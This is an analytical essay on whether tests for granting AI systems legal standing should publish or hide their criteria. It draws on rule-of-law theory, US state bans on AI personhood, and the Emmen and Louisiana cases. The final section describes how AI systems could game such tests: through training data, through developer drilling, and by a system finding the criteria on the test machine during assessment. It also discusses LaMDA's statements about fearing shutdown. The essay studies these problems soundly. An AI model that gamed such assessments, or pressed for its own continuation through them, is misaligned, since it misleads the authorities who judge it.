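# Published versus secret criteria for admitting AI systems to legal standing

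## What an admission test for AI legal standing would decide

Legal standing, in the broad sense, is recognition as a holder of rights and duties in law. Adult humans, corporations and municipalities have it, but AI systems do not. Some lawyers and philosophers have argued that some future AI systems should receive it if they meet stated criteria, several of which concern conduct, such as whether a system acts morally and keeps its promises. In an admission test, a court, agency or panel (the admitting authority) applies the criteria to a particular system (the candidate) and decides whether it gains legal standing or remains a thing in law. The authority could publish the test in full, publish part of it, or keep it secret. The importance of that choice depends first on what admission would give the candidate.

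### Standing, personhood and the right to sue

Lawyers also use "standing" in a narrower sense, to mean the right to bring a particular lawsuit. Being named as a party in a case doesn't prove standing in either sense. American courts have heard suits against goods, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that such suits give the goods no standing. They let a court take control of property whose owner is absent or unknown.

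The usual term for the broad status is legal personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, sets out its two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, which the American jurist John Chipman Gray formulated in 1909, a person is anything that has legal rights, legal duties or both. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki objects that this fits badly with how courts classify cases, because judges refuse to call animals persons even though anticruelty laws protect some animal interests. Kurki's "bundle theory" treats personhood as a cluster of separate incidents, such as the power to contract or liability for wrongs, none of which is necessary or sufficient. An infant has some and lacks others. Under this theory, an authority could admit a candidate to part of the bundle and set a different admission test for each part.

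Legal standing would let an AI system make binding contracts and own what it earns. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, defend both rights for advanced systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives the reasoning: a system that pursues its own goals needs money and computing power, so a court that can take these away can influence its behavior, whether or not the system is conscious. Access to the courts would let the system enforce its contracts and defend its property, even against its own developer.

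The fourth and largest gain is protection from deletion. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) expect that an AI person would have a right to continuity of existence, which would bar permanent deletion. They think this right would still allow an off-switch. If a system's weights (the numbers set by training) and current state are stored, it can be restarted later, so suspension takes away only its liberty, which governments routinely restrict, for example through quarantine.

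Admission also brings duties, especially liability, and creates risks for everyone else. AI Frontiers mentions that a powerful system could use property and contract rights to accumulate wealth and political influence, and that a company able to copy its systems at will could create a bloc of voters if the rights granted ever included the vote.

### Recognising a status and granting one

Alexander and colleagues divide legal persons into two kinds, fictional and natural. The law creates fictional persons. The standard example is the corporation, which begins to exist when the state registers it and which the state can dissolve. Natural persons exist before any legal act, so a birth certificate only records that a human being is a person.

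An admission test for AI systems would decide different things depending on whether the state grants legal standing for convenience or recognises it. When the state grants standing for convenience, the authority asks whether the arrangement is useful and on what terms. Claudio Zucca takes this approach in a paper on AI entities, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks who bears the cost when the entity causes harm. Owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, so they can split their activity among many entities with little capital in each, which makes a capital requirement per entity ineffective. The argument does not depend on whether the system has a mind. When the state instead recognises a status, the authority is trying to establish a fact about the candidate, and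 it can get the fact wrong.

A wrong refusal is more serious when the candidate already has the status it is refused. If a legislature declines to create a useful corporate form, some business goes undone, but nobody had a prior claim to the form and a later legislature can still create it. On Alexander and Simon's account, a natural person has fundamental rights before the state says so. Refusing to recognise an AI system that is a natural person leaves it as property that its owner may alter, sell or delete, and no appeal can reverse a deletion. Alexander and Simon also expect harm to humans. If the law gives AI systems a lower status than the systems themselves and many people think they should have, conflict may follow, as it has where states failed to recognise groups of human beings.

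Wrong admissions would probably do more harm on the recognition route too, because they would be harder to reverse. A state may dissolve a corporation at its discretion, but it may not revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. An authority that discovered it had admitted a system that only appeared to qualify would have to prove the mistake against a party with a lawyer and a right of appeal.

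*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the distinction. It holds that communities confer every kind of personhood, including the natural kind, often to solve practical problems. If that is right, there is no hidden fact about personhood for an authority to miss, and a refusal can be unwise but hardly false. That would remove part of the case for secret tests, since the point of secrecy is to get a more accurate answer. But accuracy would still matter. A community that lets an AI system make contracts because the system performs them still wants to know whether it will keep performing them after admission, and a test can get that wrong under any theory of personhood.

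### What existing proposals ask of a candidate

Alexander and Simon propose six criteria for natural personhood: reasoning ability, autonomy, persistent identity over time, sentience or consciousness, a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles, and the ability to make and keep promises. They do not insist that any one of these is necessary, and leave the final list to lawmakers. They also say that no existing system qualifies.

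Several of these terms mean more here than they do in AI research. In the legal and philosophical tradition that Alexander and Simon draw on, reasoning includes the capacity to take responsibility for a decision, so a system could surpass every problem-solving benchmark and still lack it. Persistent identity requires that a system can be held responsible later for what it did earlier. Alexander and Simon think a chatbot's persona does not meet this requirement because it runs in many short-lived copies, but a robot with its own long-term memory and no possibility of a backup might be easier to certify. They concede that there are no universally accepted indicators of sentience or consciousness.

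They call for some openness. They write that promise-keeping and moral inclination need to be "articulated as clearly as possible" because both bear on safety. They also ask for publicly available rules and procedures at the hearings that would decide whether to keep a dangerous AI person suspended, but those hearings concern systems that have already been admitted. An authority can also state a criterion clearly while keeping its test questions secret, so the demand for clarity does not settle how much of an admission test should be public.

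Graduated schemes replace the single admission decision with several. "AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale", a law professor's book chapter quoted in *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, rejects an "on-off binary switch" in favour of a bundle of rights and responsibilities that develops along the lines of existing case law. Another graduated scheme uses thresholds of consciousness, self-awareness and agency to sort systems into five tiers, and only the highest tier carries limited civil rights. Regulators apply transparent, repeatable assessments, and although repeatability is useful in a measurement, it also makes the assessments easier to rehearse for.

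Another idea, current in online discussion of AI safety, is to make the rights "qualified", meaning conditional and revocable. For example, a system might be allowed to hold patents but lose them all if it broke the law. This would give it a reason to obey the law, and the test would in effect continue after admission, because later conduct would also count. The idea includes clear, predefined circumstances in which the state may limit a right, which comes close to publishing the criteria for expulsion, but it leaves the criteria for entry open.

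Leibo and colleagues ask which obligations it is useful to attach to which system in which context, rather than listing criteria for standing. Their example is an AI agent that pays its own server bills, outlives its owner and years later causes harm. Maritime courts can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, and a court might similarly seize the agent's operating capital without testing the agent for consciousness. (Alexander and colleagues would call arresting a ship a way to reach property, not a legal recognition of the ship.) Leibo and colleagues do make status depend on adherence to a community's norms. An entity can hardly adhere to norms it has no way of learning, so their approach favours making rules of conduct public, but this does not show that admission tests should be public too.

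These writers favour openness where they mention it. They do not settle the narrower issue of whether an authority may publish the standard but keep the test questions secret.

Some critics doubt that testing individual systems is the right approach. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel sees the main threat to human rights and status in the common practice of basing AI entitlements on a system's individual characteristics, as an admission test would. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) treat consciousness as necessary for human-like rights and argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. If they are right, even a perfect record of good conduct would not establish whether a system meets that condition.

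### The law in late 2026

No authority runs such a test today. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. In the United States, legislators have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers counted such bills in twelve states since 2022. It listed four that were enacted, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026), and described all four as bans.

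The four laws take different approaches. Under Idaho's statute, AI "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's expressly covers recognition as well, forbidding any governmental entity to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI system. Liebman reports that North Dakota legislators replaced the prohibition in their bill with a general definition of "person" before passing it. Tennessee's law also works through a definition. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. A definition governs how judges read statutes, but its effect on rules that judges make themselves is less certain.

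These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through the common law. Judges had seemed the most likely to face the question first. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, called legal personhood a "flexible and political concept" in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) and expected courts to confront hard ethical questions about extending it to AI. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost criticises the state laws and bills for having no sunset clause and no mechanism for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending in June 2026.

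More bills have been proposed, with mixed prospects. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the state was not among the four that AI Frontiers listed in September. *Ohio House Bill 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and deny them any form of legal personhood. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the legislature would probably miss its December deadline for AI legislation in general. The sponsor of House Bill 469, Thad Claggett, chairs the House technology committee and considers none of the eight AI bills before it ready for a vote, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. According to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, a Kentucky representative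 has requested a bill for 2027 to establish that AI is not a person.

Some sponsors give religious reasons. Others say they fear that companies will blame their own software for accidents. This matters for the design of a test because a developer that expects to shed liability when its product becomes a legal person has a strong motive to get the product admitted, whatever the product is like.

### The four layers of a criterion

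People who argue about whether criteria should be public often have different things in mind. A criterion has four layers, and an authority can publish or withhold each of them separately. Take the sixth item on Alexander and Simon's list, the ability to make and keep promises, and suppose that an authority turns it into a test. (The contract and the pass mark below are illustrations and come from no actual proposal.)

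| Layer | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The quality required | The candidate keeps its commitments |
| Indicator | The observable sign of that quality | Performance on contracts that the authority assigns |
| Test items | The particular tasks | A year of bookkeeping at a fixed fee, with a better-paid offer from someone else in month five, and other contracts like it |
| Threshold | The score needed | Full performance of 95 contracts out of 100 |

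The authority cares about the standard but can only observe the layers beneath it. Performance on assigned contracts is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality nobody can measure directly. A reliable system keeps its commitments when no one is checking and when far more than a bookkeeping fee is at stake, but the authority has to guess whether a system will do that from a sample of a hundred assigned contracts.

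Gaming a test means changing the behaviour it measures without changing the quality it exists to detect. A developer who has read the published standard would be gaming it by training a system to recognise and perform contracts of the assigned type while leaving it as ready as before to drop any other contract for a better offer. Building a system that really is more dependable would not be gaming. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Contract performance might track reliability quite well until legal standing depends on it. The loss would be especially awkward for Alexander and Simon, who want their criteria to serve both as signs of personhood and as the grounds of the rights that follow, because a system that gamed the test would show the signs without having the grounds.

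People and systems that a rule binds or excludes need to know the rule to comply with it or contest it, which is a reason to publish all four layers, down to the pass mark. But publishing each layer also shows developers more precisely what to produce. If a capable system can produce the behaviour without the disposition behind it, a pass becomes weaker evidence as the test becomes better known. An authority that keeps the test secret may get better evidence from it, but it asks the candidate, the developer and the public to accept a verdict they cannot check. With a corporate-style grant, the state can correct a false pass by dissolving the entity and a false refusal by granting the status later, but neither remedy is safe to rely on when the authority claims to be recognising a person.

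## Why the rule of law asks for public criteria

Legal theorists mostly use "the rule of law" to refer to a list of features of a good legal system. Celano's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* gives a typical list: laws should be public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and general, possible to obey and laid down in advance, and unbiased judges should hear both sides of a dispute. Such lists regularly include publicity, but theorists defend it for different reasons. The differences matter for an admission test because a good reason to publish the standard may not be a reason to publish the test items.

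### Rules that can guide conduct

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code, declares it a state secret and announces that he will decide his subjects' disputes by it. His subjects resent this because, even if he applies the code faithfully, they have no way of learning what it says.

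Fuller thinks publishing laws is worth the trouble even if only one person in a hundred studies the law of their trade, because others copy those who do. Publication also lets people criticise laws and notice when officials ignore them.

Joseph Raz, in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), compares the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. Sharpness enables a knife to cut, and the rule of law enables law to guide conduct, which it cannot do if people are unable to find out what it is. Raz also connects the rule of law to dignity. People plan their lives around what they expect the law to do, and a state that encourages an expectation and then defeats it does something close to entrapment. Celano goes further, arguing that it is normally unjust to blame and punish someone for breaking a rule that nobody had made known to them, at least if they could not have learned it in any other way.

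That principle applies only loosely to an admission test. A refusal is not a punishment, though the deletion that might follow would be worse than most punishments. And even if no official said so, a system trained on human writing could know that people expect promises to be kept, but it could not work out that its legal status depended on keeping them, or how many lapses a panel would forgive.

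To provide guidance, the authority must therefore publish the standard, the indicator and at least a rough threshold, but it need not publish the test items. A learner driver needs to know that she must give way at a roundabout, but not which roundabouts are on the examiner's route.

Celano proposes that law is public when it is common knowledge: everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He imagines a state that sends every citizen the law in a sealed envelope. Everyone would know the law, but nobody would know that the others knew it, and he expects most people to feel that such law was not public. One of his reasons for requiring common knowledge is that people can plan only if they can predict how others will act under the law and how officials will treat those others. This matters for admitting AI systems to legal standing because admission affects third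 parties. A firm that signs a contract with an AI system needs to know whether the system can be held to it and what the system had to do to gain that status. The firm would not learn this if the criteria were disclosed only to the developer, in confidence.

### Rules meant to improve conduct

Guidance matters more when the criteria concern conduct. Suppose a legislature offers legal standing to systems that keep their commitments, partly to encourage more systems to do so. A developer won't spend money on reliability to meet the criteria unless it knows that reliability counts. A system with goals of its own must also know this to weigh the gain from breaking a contract against the loss of a chance at legal standing. If nobody knows the rule, the legislature gets only the good conduct it would have had anyway.

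An authority needs this effect if it wants to encourage a quality rather than only measure it. But it can encourage the quality without publishing everything. A taxpayer who knows which deductions are illegal has a reason to avoid them all, even without knowing which returns the tax office will audit. The threshold is a harder case, because candidates may not try to meet a pass mark they believe is out of reach.

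Conduct produced by a reward may last only as long as the reward. On the grant view of legal standing, the state can manage this problem by keeping standing revocable. The problem is more serious on the recognition view, because Alexander and Simon's list includes a robust inclination to act on moral principles, and a system that behaved well in order to be admitted would have shown mainly that it responds to incentives. The stronger the incentive a published rule creates, the less the resulting conduct shows about what the system would do without one.

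It is also unclear whom a published criterion guides. Celano describes a legal command as a tool that works only if the person it affects understands how it works. He contrasts this with changing people's behavior by altering their surroundings or preferences without their knowledge. A developer that reads a published criterion and retrains its system to satisfy it has been guided by law in Celano's sense, but the system may only have been altered. The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to inform developers, but it is a reason to inform candidate systems only if they can read a rule and change what they do because of it.

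### Decisions that people can contest

Manes (2018) focuses less on planning than on what happens to someone after an official decision. *Secret Law* is about rules that American national security agencies treat as binding but do not publish. One of its main examples is the No-Fly List, which bars people from flying in US airspace. For years the government disclosed only that officials needed "reasonable suspicion" to put someone on a watch list. It did not say what they had to suspect the person of, or how anyone could get off the list. Journalists published the leaked rulebook in July 2014. After long litigation, the government described the general criteria for the No-Fly List but kept the details secret.

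Manes argues that such secrecy shifts the balance of power between individual and state. A driver stopped by police can find out what the officer may lawfully demand, and can challenge the officer later. A traveller on a secret list cannot point to a violation of the rules, and officials who know this have little reason to be careful. In one case an FBI agent misunderstood a routine form and put a Stanford graduate student on the list. She sued, and the government defended her listing through two appeals. The mistake came to light only at trial, and the court ruled eight years after she filed the case.

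Publishing the rules alone would not have exposed that mistake, because the agent had not applied them. The student needed the reasons for the decision about her. An AI candidate might be in a similar position if, for example, a panel wrongly refused it after scoring another system's answers under the candidate's name. Any accuracy gained through secrecy has to be weighed against the mistakes that outsiders cannot find.

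Contesting a refusal therefore requires more detailed disclosure than guidance does. The candidate's side needs the standard, the indicator and the threshold, as well as the items the candidate faced and how the panel scored them. But it needs the items only after the decision, and nobody has to publish them. If the authority plans to reuse the items, even this limited disclosure has a drawback, because a developer that contests one refusal learns something about the next test.

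Publishing vague criteria does not satisfy the rule of law. Manes ranks disclosures by how finely they describe a rule. A public statement that surveillance will be consistent with the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches, is at the uninformative end. Hardly anyone could use that statement to show that a particular search was unlawful. If an admitting authority published only "the candidate keeps its commitments", that disclosure would be near the same end of the scale.

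### Equality between officials and everyone else

In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder argues that the rule of law protects equality, and that being able to predict what officials will do is not its main point. He points out that people could foresee some retroactive punishments, for instance where politicians are already denouncing a drug that is still legal, but that such punishments would still violate the rule of law. Officials who use force without having to explain themselves treat other people as inferiors, which he calls hubris, after the Athenian offence of insulting violence. They also give people a reason to fear and flatter them, which he calls terror.

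Gowder illustrates the first wrong with a defendant who asks why she is going to jail. If the judge says "because I don't like you," he has given a reason, but it puts her at his mercy. "Because your conduct posed a danger to the community" is a better reason, but it lets the judge decide which dangers count. Only a reason drawn from existing law shows that the decision does not rest on his judgment alone, because legislators and earlier judges shaped the rule and an appeal court can check how he applied it.

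Publicity in Gowder's account has three parts. People must be able to learn the rules under which officials coerce them, officials must explain a decision on reasonable demand, and the person affected must have a chance to argue. For an admission test, that means publishing the standard, indicator and threshold. Disclosing the test items falls under the duty to explain, and Gowder lets the required detail vary with the circumstances. An explanation such as "You failed contract 37 by taking a better offer in month five" would give a candidate's lawyer something to dispute, but "you did not show sufficient reliability" would not.

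Gowder's requirements apply when the state uses coercion, and refusing to admit a candidate may not be coercive. On the grant view, a refusal leaves things as they were, but on the recognition view, courts and police may go on enforcing an owner's power over a person. Whether the equality argument applies to the candidate therefore depends partly on whether the candidate is a person, which the test is supposed to establish.

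### What a state does in its people's name

Citizens also have a claim to know the rules by which their state acts, even rules that don't affect them directly. Christopher Kutz argues in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) that secret law undermines a government's right to rule. In a passage that Manes quotes, Kutz says that a government's claim to rule is founded in law and aspires to be more than "thuggish control". On this view, secret rules are objectionable even if they are wise and harm nobody, because citizens don't know what the state does in their name.

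John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains a similar idea. It assumes that in a well-ordered society everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them. His later work adds the more demanding requirement that the justification of those principles also be public. Rawls's condition applies to the principles that govern a society's basic institutions. Those principles surely cover who can hold rights, so his condition would apply to the standard for admission and the reasons for choosing it, but it's hard to see how it could apply to a particular bookkeeping contract.

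Manes uses Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to show why knowing the standard may not be enough. The section let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to an investigation. Its text was public, but a special court's interpretation of it was secret. When the provision came up for renewal, civil liberties groups campaigned against the use they feared most, searches of library records. They were arguing about the wrong use, because the court had been reading the provision since 2006 to allow the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the interpretation in 2013, computer scientists and lawyers began to find problems that the closed court had missed or never considered, and Congress narrowed the law.

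An admission test could go wrong in the same way. Citizens might approve of admitting systems with a "robust moral inclination" and never learn that the panel measures it with a questionnaire. So democratic accountability requires publishing the indicator as well as the standard, and probably the threshold too, since pass marks of 60 and 99 are different policies. Publishing the indicator would also let outside researchers judge whether it measures anything worthwhile, but it would help developers who are looking for easy ways to satisfy it.

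### Reasons for keeping some rules quiet

Few of these writers claim that laws must always be public. Celano says his arguments give only pro tanto reasons for publicity, which other considerations can outweigh, and that the rule of law is one political ideal among several. Raz makes the same concession, and Fuller allowed for cases in which a state must keep a law secret out of "grim necessity". They disagree mostly about which reasons are good enough to justify secrecy. The most important one here is preventing evasion, which Manes accepts in some cases. But he notes that nearly any published rule helps somebody evade it, so the mere possibility of evasion cannot be enough.

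Celano also concedes that hardly anybody knows the law. Modern legal systems are too large, and most people depend on lawyers. His realistic minimum is that the public knows roughly how laws are made and that anyone, with a lawyer's help, can find the laws in an official record. *Access, Promulgation, and Propaganda* makes the related point that citizens may be ignorant of most properly published laws, but people without legal training must still be able to find out what the law is. By that measure, an authority could publish its criteria and still fall short if only machine learning researchers could understand them, but it would not fall short just because few people read them.

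The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick posed a deeper challenge in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that an act may be right if done secretly, even though it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to everyone. Some exceptions to a moral rule do good as long as few people know of them, but would do harm if everyone started making them. If results are what matter, a policy that works better unannounced should stay unannounced. Sidgwick saw that this reasoning applies to itself, and concluded that the belief that secrecy can make an act right should also be kept fairly secret. Bernard Williams later called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

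Rawls's publicity condition rules out secret criteria from the start, but a utilitarian has no reason to accept that condition. In practice, though, secret criteria would cause suspicion. An admitting authority can hide its criteria but hardly its existence, because the systems it admits will sign contracts and appear in court, so people will know that secret criteria exist. A follower of Sidgwick would have to weigh that suspicion against the benefits of secrecy, and might still favor secrecy.

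Manes discusses a cruder version of the argument, which says that officials may hide a good law from a public that would foolishly abolish it. He replies that when Americans have learned of controversial security programmes, they have mostly kept them with minor changes. That is some evidence against the fear that the public would abolish good laws, though people might react differently to learning how machines acquire rights.

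Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) challenges the assumption that more openness makes government better. When officials deliberate in public, they may posture for the audience and find it harder to compromise, and interest groups can check whether the officials they lobbied are doing as they were asked. An AI company with billions at stake would be one such group. But this argument is mainly about watching officials at work, so it supports letting a panel discuss a candidate in private much more than it supports hiding the rules the panel applies. Courts have long combined private deliberation with public law and published reasons.

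### Who is entitled to know

People are normally entitled to know the laws that govern them. An AI candidate is not yet a legal subject, and the criteria are meant to decide whether it should become one. The human public, the developer and the candidate itself might each have a claim to know the criteria.

The public has the clearest claim to know the criteria. People will make contracts with admitted systems, compete with them, sue them, and be sued by them, and the officials who admit the systems act in the public's name. Citizens would therefore be entitled to know the terms on which their state grants property rights even if none of the candidates had a mind.

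The developer is already a legal person, and the decision may take an asset from it or relieve it of a liability. It can therefore ask for rules it can follow and reasons it can contest. But its interests may differ from those of its system. If it wants the system to remain property, it has little reason to appeal a refusal. The developer is also the party most able to misuse whatever the authority discloses to it.

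Whether a candidate has its own claim to fair treatment depends on the theory of legal standing. On the grant view, admission creates standing, so the candidate has no such claim beforehand, and the authority owes an explanation only to the humans involved. On the recognition view, admission confirms a status the candidate already had, so a qualifying candidate was entitled to fair treatment during the test. The authority can't make fair treatment conditional on passing, because a qualifying candidate may fail if the test is unfair. It would have to treat every serious candidate as a possible person until it had decided, and give reasons to those it refused.

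Courts have faced a milder form of this circle. In *Ng Fung Ho v. White* (1922), immigration officials wanted to deport people who claimed to be American citizens. The government could deport them only if the claim was false. The US Supreme Court held that residents who supported such a claim with evidence were entitled to have a judge decide it, without first having to prove their citizenship. But nobody doubted that they were persons, whatever their nationality. An AI system that fails a sound test may turn out never to have been something that could be owed a hearing.

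Gowder draws the boundary differently, extending the rule of law's protection to everyone the state claims authority to command, including foreigners stopped at the border and people the state has disenfranchised or enslaved. Enslaved people were legally property, but the state also gave them orders through law and punished them for disobeying, so being property does not by itself put someone outside the protection. Statutes on AI currently impose duties on developers and users. If a legislature began to impose duties directly on AI systems, Gowder's test would start to favour telling the systems what those duties were. He leaves open whether groups and corporate bodies have a claim to such protection, and he does not discuss machines.

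### Naturalisation by ballot in Emmen

On 12 March 2000 the voters of Emmen, a Swiss municipality near Lucerne, decided 23 applications for citizenship by secret ballot. They accepted four, all from Italians, and rejected the other 19, most of them from people from the former Yugoslavia. Federal law set conditions for naturalisation, such as integration into Swiss life and respect for Swiss law, but nothing made voters apply them or explain why they had voted no.

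On 9 July 2003 Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court, gave two rulings on naturalisation by ballot. Some of the rejected applicants had brought the Emmen case. The court could not question the voters, but it inferred from the pattern of results that they had discriminated against the applicants because of their origin. In the other case, the court held invalid a proposal by the Swiss People's Party to put naturalisations in the city of Zurich to a popular vote. It ruled that anyone refused citizenship has a constitutional right to reasons, which a secret ballot can't provide.

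The court ruled this way even though the applicants had no right to be naturalised. It regarded naturalisation as a decision about an individual's legal status, in which voters exercise public power and must respect fundamental rights. The People's Party responded with a national initiative to let municipalities choose their own procedure and to make the outcome final. On 1 June 2008 about 64 per cent of voters rejected it. Since 2009 federal law has let municipal assemblies vote on applications but required reasons for a refusal.

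The duty to give reasons probably made a practical difference. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) compares naturalisation rates in about 1,400 municipalities over time. Rates rose by about 60 per cent once elected politicians decided instead of voters, and rose more for the more marginalised groups. Hainmueller and Hangartner point out that politicians had to justify a refusal and might have to defend it in court. Politicians may differ from voters in other ways too, so the study does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

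The Zurich ruling is the more useful of the two for AI candidates, because it suggests that "we owed you nothing" is a poor defence of an unexplained refusal, even on the grant view. But the court was protecting people who already had fundamental rights and could go to court to enforce them. An AI candidate has no such rights and can't go to court, so somebody else would have to bring its case. The court also condemned decisions without reasons, which doesn't rule out secret questions. A panel could keep its test items secret and still tell a refused candidate which requirement it had failed.

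### Louisiana's interpretation test

Louisiana's 1921 constitution required would-be voters to be able to give a reasonable interpretation of any section of the state or federal constitution. Officials called registrars chose the section and judged the answer. The test mattered little while other devices kept Black citizens from voting. After the courts struck those devices down and Black registration rose, registrars in at least 21 parishes (the state's counties) began applying the test in the 1950s. One white applicant passed with the answer "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

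In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the test. Justice Hugo Black wrote that registrars had failed highly educated Black applicants who had more schooling than the registrars themselves, and called the requirement "not a test but a trap". The state had since introduced a uniform citizenship test. The Court upheld an order that barred its use in the 21 parishes until all voters there had re-registered, because most white voters were already on the rolls and would never have had to take it.

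Louisiana's standard and indicator were both public. The state constitution said that voters had to interpret a section of it. This did not protect voters, because each registrar chose the section and kept the threshold for passing to himself. An admitting authority would be open to the same abuse if it published its standard but let individual examiners decide what counted as "keeping commitments". The examiners could favour a company or a kind of system, and the published standard would make the result look lawful.

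But Louisiana's registrars and the voters of Emmen had no fixed criteria, secret or public. Gowder treats having no rules that bind officials and hiding such rules as separate failures. A secret test with fixed answers and a fixed pass mark, scored the same way for everyone, would have removed the power that the registrars abused. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence against unconstrained discretion than against secrecy. Secrecy does, however, make discretion hard to detect. As Gowder says of Josef K., the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*, someone who can't see the rules can't tell whether there are any.

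Publishing the Louisiana questions in advance would also have done little damage, because an applicant who studied the constitution in order to pass would have ended up knowing it, which is what the test was said to measure. An AI system trained on published contracts, however, might not become any more reliable.

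## How published criteria come to be gamed

Publishing an admission test can change its results in three ways. The text of the test may end up in a model's training data, the developer may train its system for the test, or the system may infer during the assessment what the panel is looking for. These involve different degrees of intent, so a rule against cheating would stop only some of the gaming.

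### Training data, practice and adaptation

Suppose the authority states on its website that a candidate passes the promise-keeping test if it fully performs 95 of 100 assigned contracts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. A developer gathering text for its next model will probably collect the authority's page, along with news stories, law firms' briefings and forum arguments about what the panel wants. The finished model may then behave in ways the panel counts as reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the developer may not know that the page was in the collection.

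To train towards the test, a developer deliberately writes practice contracts in the published style, rewards the system for performing them and stops when the score reaches 95. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone. An engineer may sincerely believe that such practice makes a system dependable in general, and sometimes it does. A developer can also get the same result without any practice, by building ten versions of a system for other reasons and submitting whichever scores best on the published test.

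A system may also adapt while the panel is judging it. It might find the criterion in a document it is free to search, in files on the machine that runs the test, or in what it retained from training. To adapt this way, a system must have been disposed by training to seek high scores, or admission itself, and must be able to tell an assigned contract from an ordinary one. This doesn't depend on whether a machine can intend anything, which philosophers dispute.

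Publishing test items makes it easier for a system to memorise the answers, whether its developer drills it on them or the items enter its training set by accident. A penalty for cheating might deter the drilling, but it would not prevent accidental inclusion.

### The gaming problem for signs of sentience

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described the training-data route in *What Has Feelings?* (2023), an *Aeon* essay about sentience, the capacity to feel. They begin with Google's language model LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, an engineer who leaked conversations with it because he had come to believe it was sentient. In those conversations, LaMDA produced statements about a deep fear of being turned off. Google called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" and fired him for violating its data security policies. Andrews and Birch argue that such statements aren't evidence of fear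 when they come from LaMDA, as they would be from a person. Their reason is that human writing is full of information about which descriptions of feelings people believe, and LaMDA's designers built it to continue text as a human would.

The gaming problem can arise without any intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses on it. The robot registers pressure and maps it to an expression. Nobody designed it to seem sentient, but Birch points out in *Testing for Sentience in AI* (2024) that a visitor given no explanation might think the doctors were torturing it.

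Researchers who study animals look for many different signs of pain, since any one sign might have another cause. An animal may tend a wound, give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, and keep away from the place where the harm occurred. A long and varied list of signs makes pain the best explanation, because the animal doesn't know what is on the list. Birch argues that lengthening the list doesn't help with an AI system that has information about the criteria. The system might show every sign because it is sentient, or because it has learned what persuades people and persuading them serves some goal, such as a high user-satisfaction score. He compares the second case to a company that knows what customers take as signs of environmental responsibility and fakes them.

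The *Aeon* essay also gives a small example of how publication can weaken evidence. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that is asked for advertising copy for a soldering iron but insists on discussing its own misery. They note that their article would soon be in the training data of some models, after which the same behavior would prove very little, even if it might have looked like good evidence before.

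Most of the gaming problem would exist even if an authority published nothing. People have written about their feelings for thousands of years, and no panel can withdraw that text. A panel that hid its criteria for sentience would conceal only which of the familiar signs it counts and how many it requires.

Birch has kept to this position. In early 2025 he told Eliza Strickland, in *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, that language models "game our criteria", whereas researchers studying a mouse don't have to worry about what it knows about persuading humans. He didn't think the evidence made these models candidates for sentience, but he feared that people might create a sentient system without realising it. In April 2026 QOSHE's *Is AI already conscious?* reported that he argued against quickly dismissing the idea that AI systems could have some form of consciousness.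 The two statements are consistent, because gaming removes a reason to believe that a system is sentient without giving any reason to believe that it isn't. A panel that discovered its sentience criterion had been gamed would therefore be as uncertain as it was before applying the criterion, and couldn't treat the discovery as grounds for refusal.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* accepts that gaming is a threat but holds that behavioural signs could still have some value. This is plausible because training data makes some signs much easier to produce than others.

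### From feelings to promises

Novels, court judgments on witnesses and guides to job interviews also describe how reliable people behave. Such people admit mistakes, mention conflicts of interest and keep promises that have become hard to keep. A language model can reproduce all of this in words, so if the panel measured reliability with an interview or a questionnaire, a model could game a test of promise-keeping much as it could game a test of pain.

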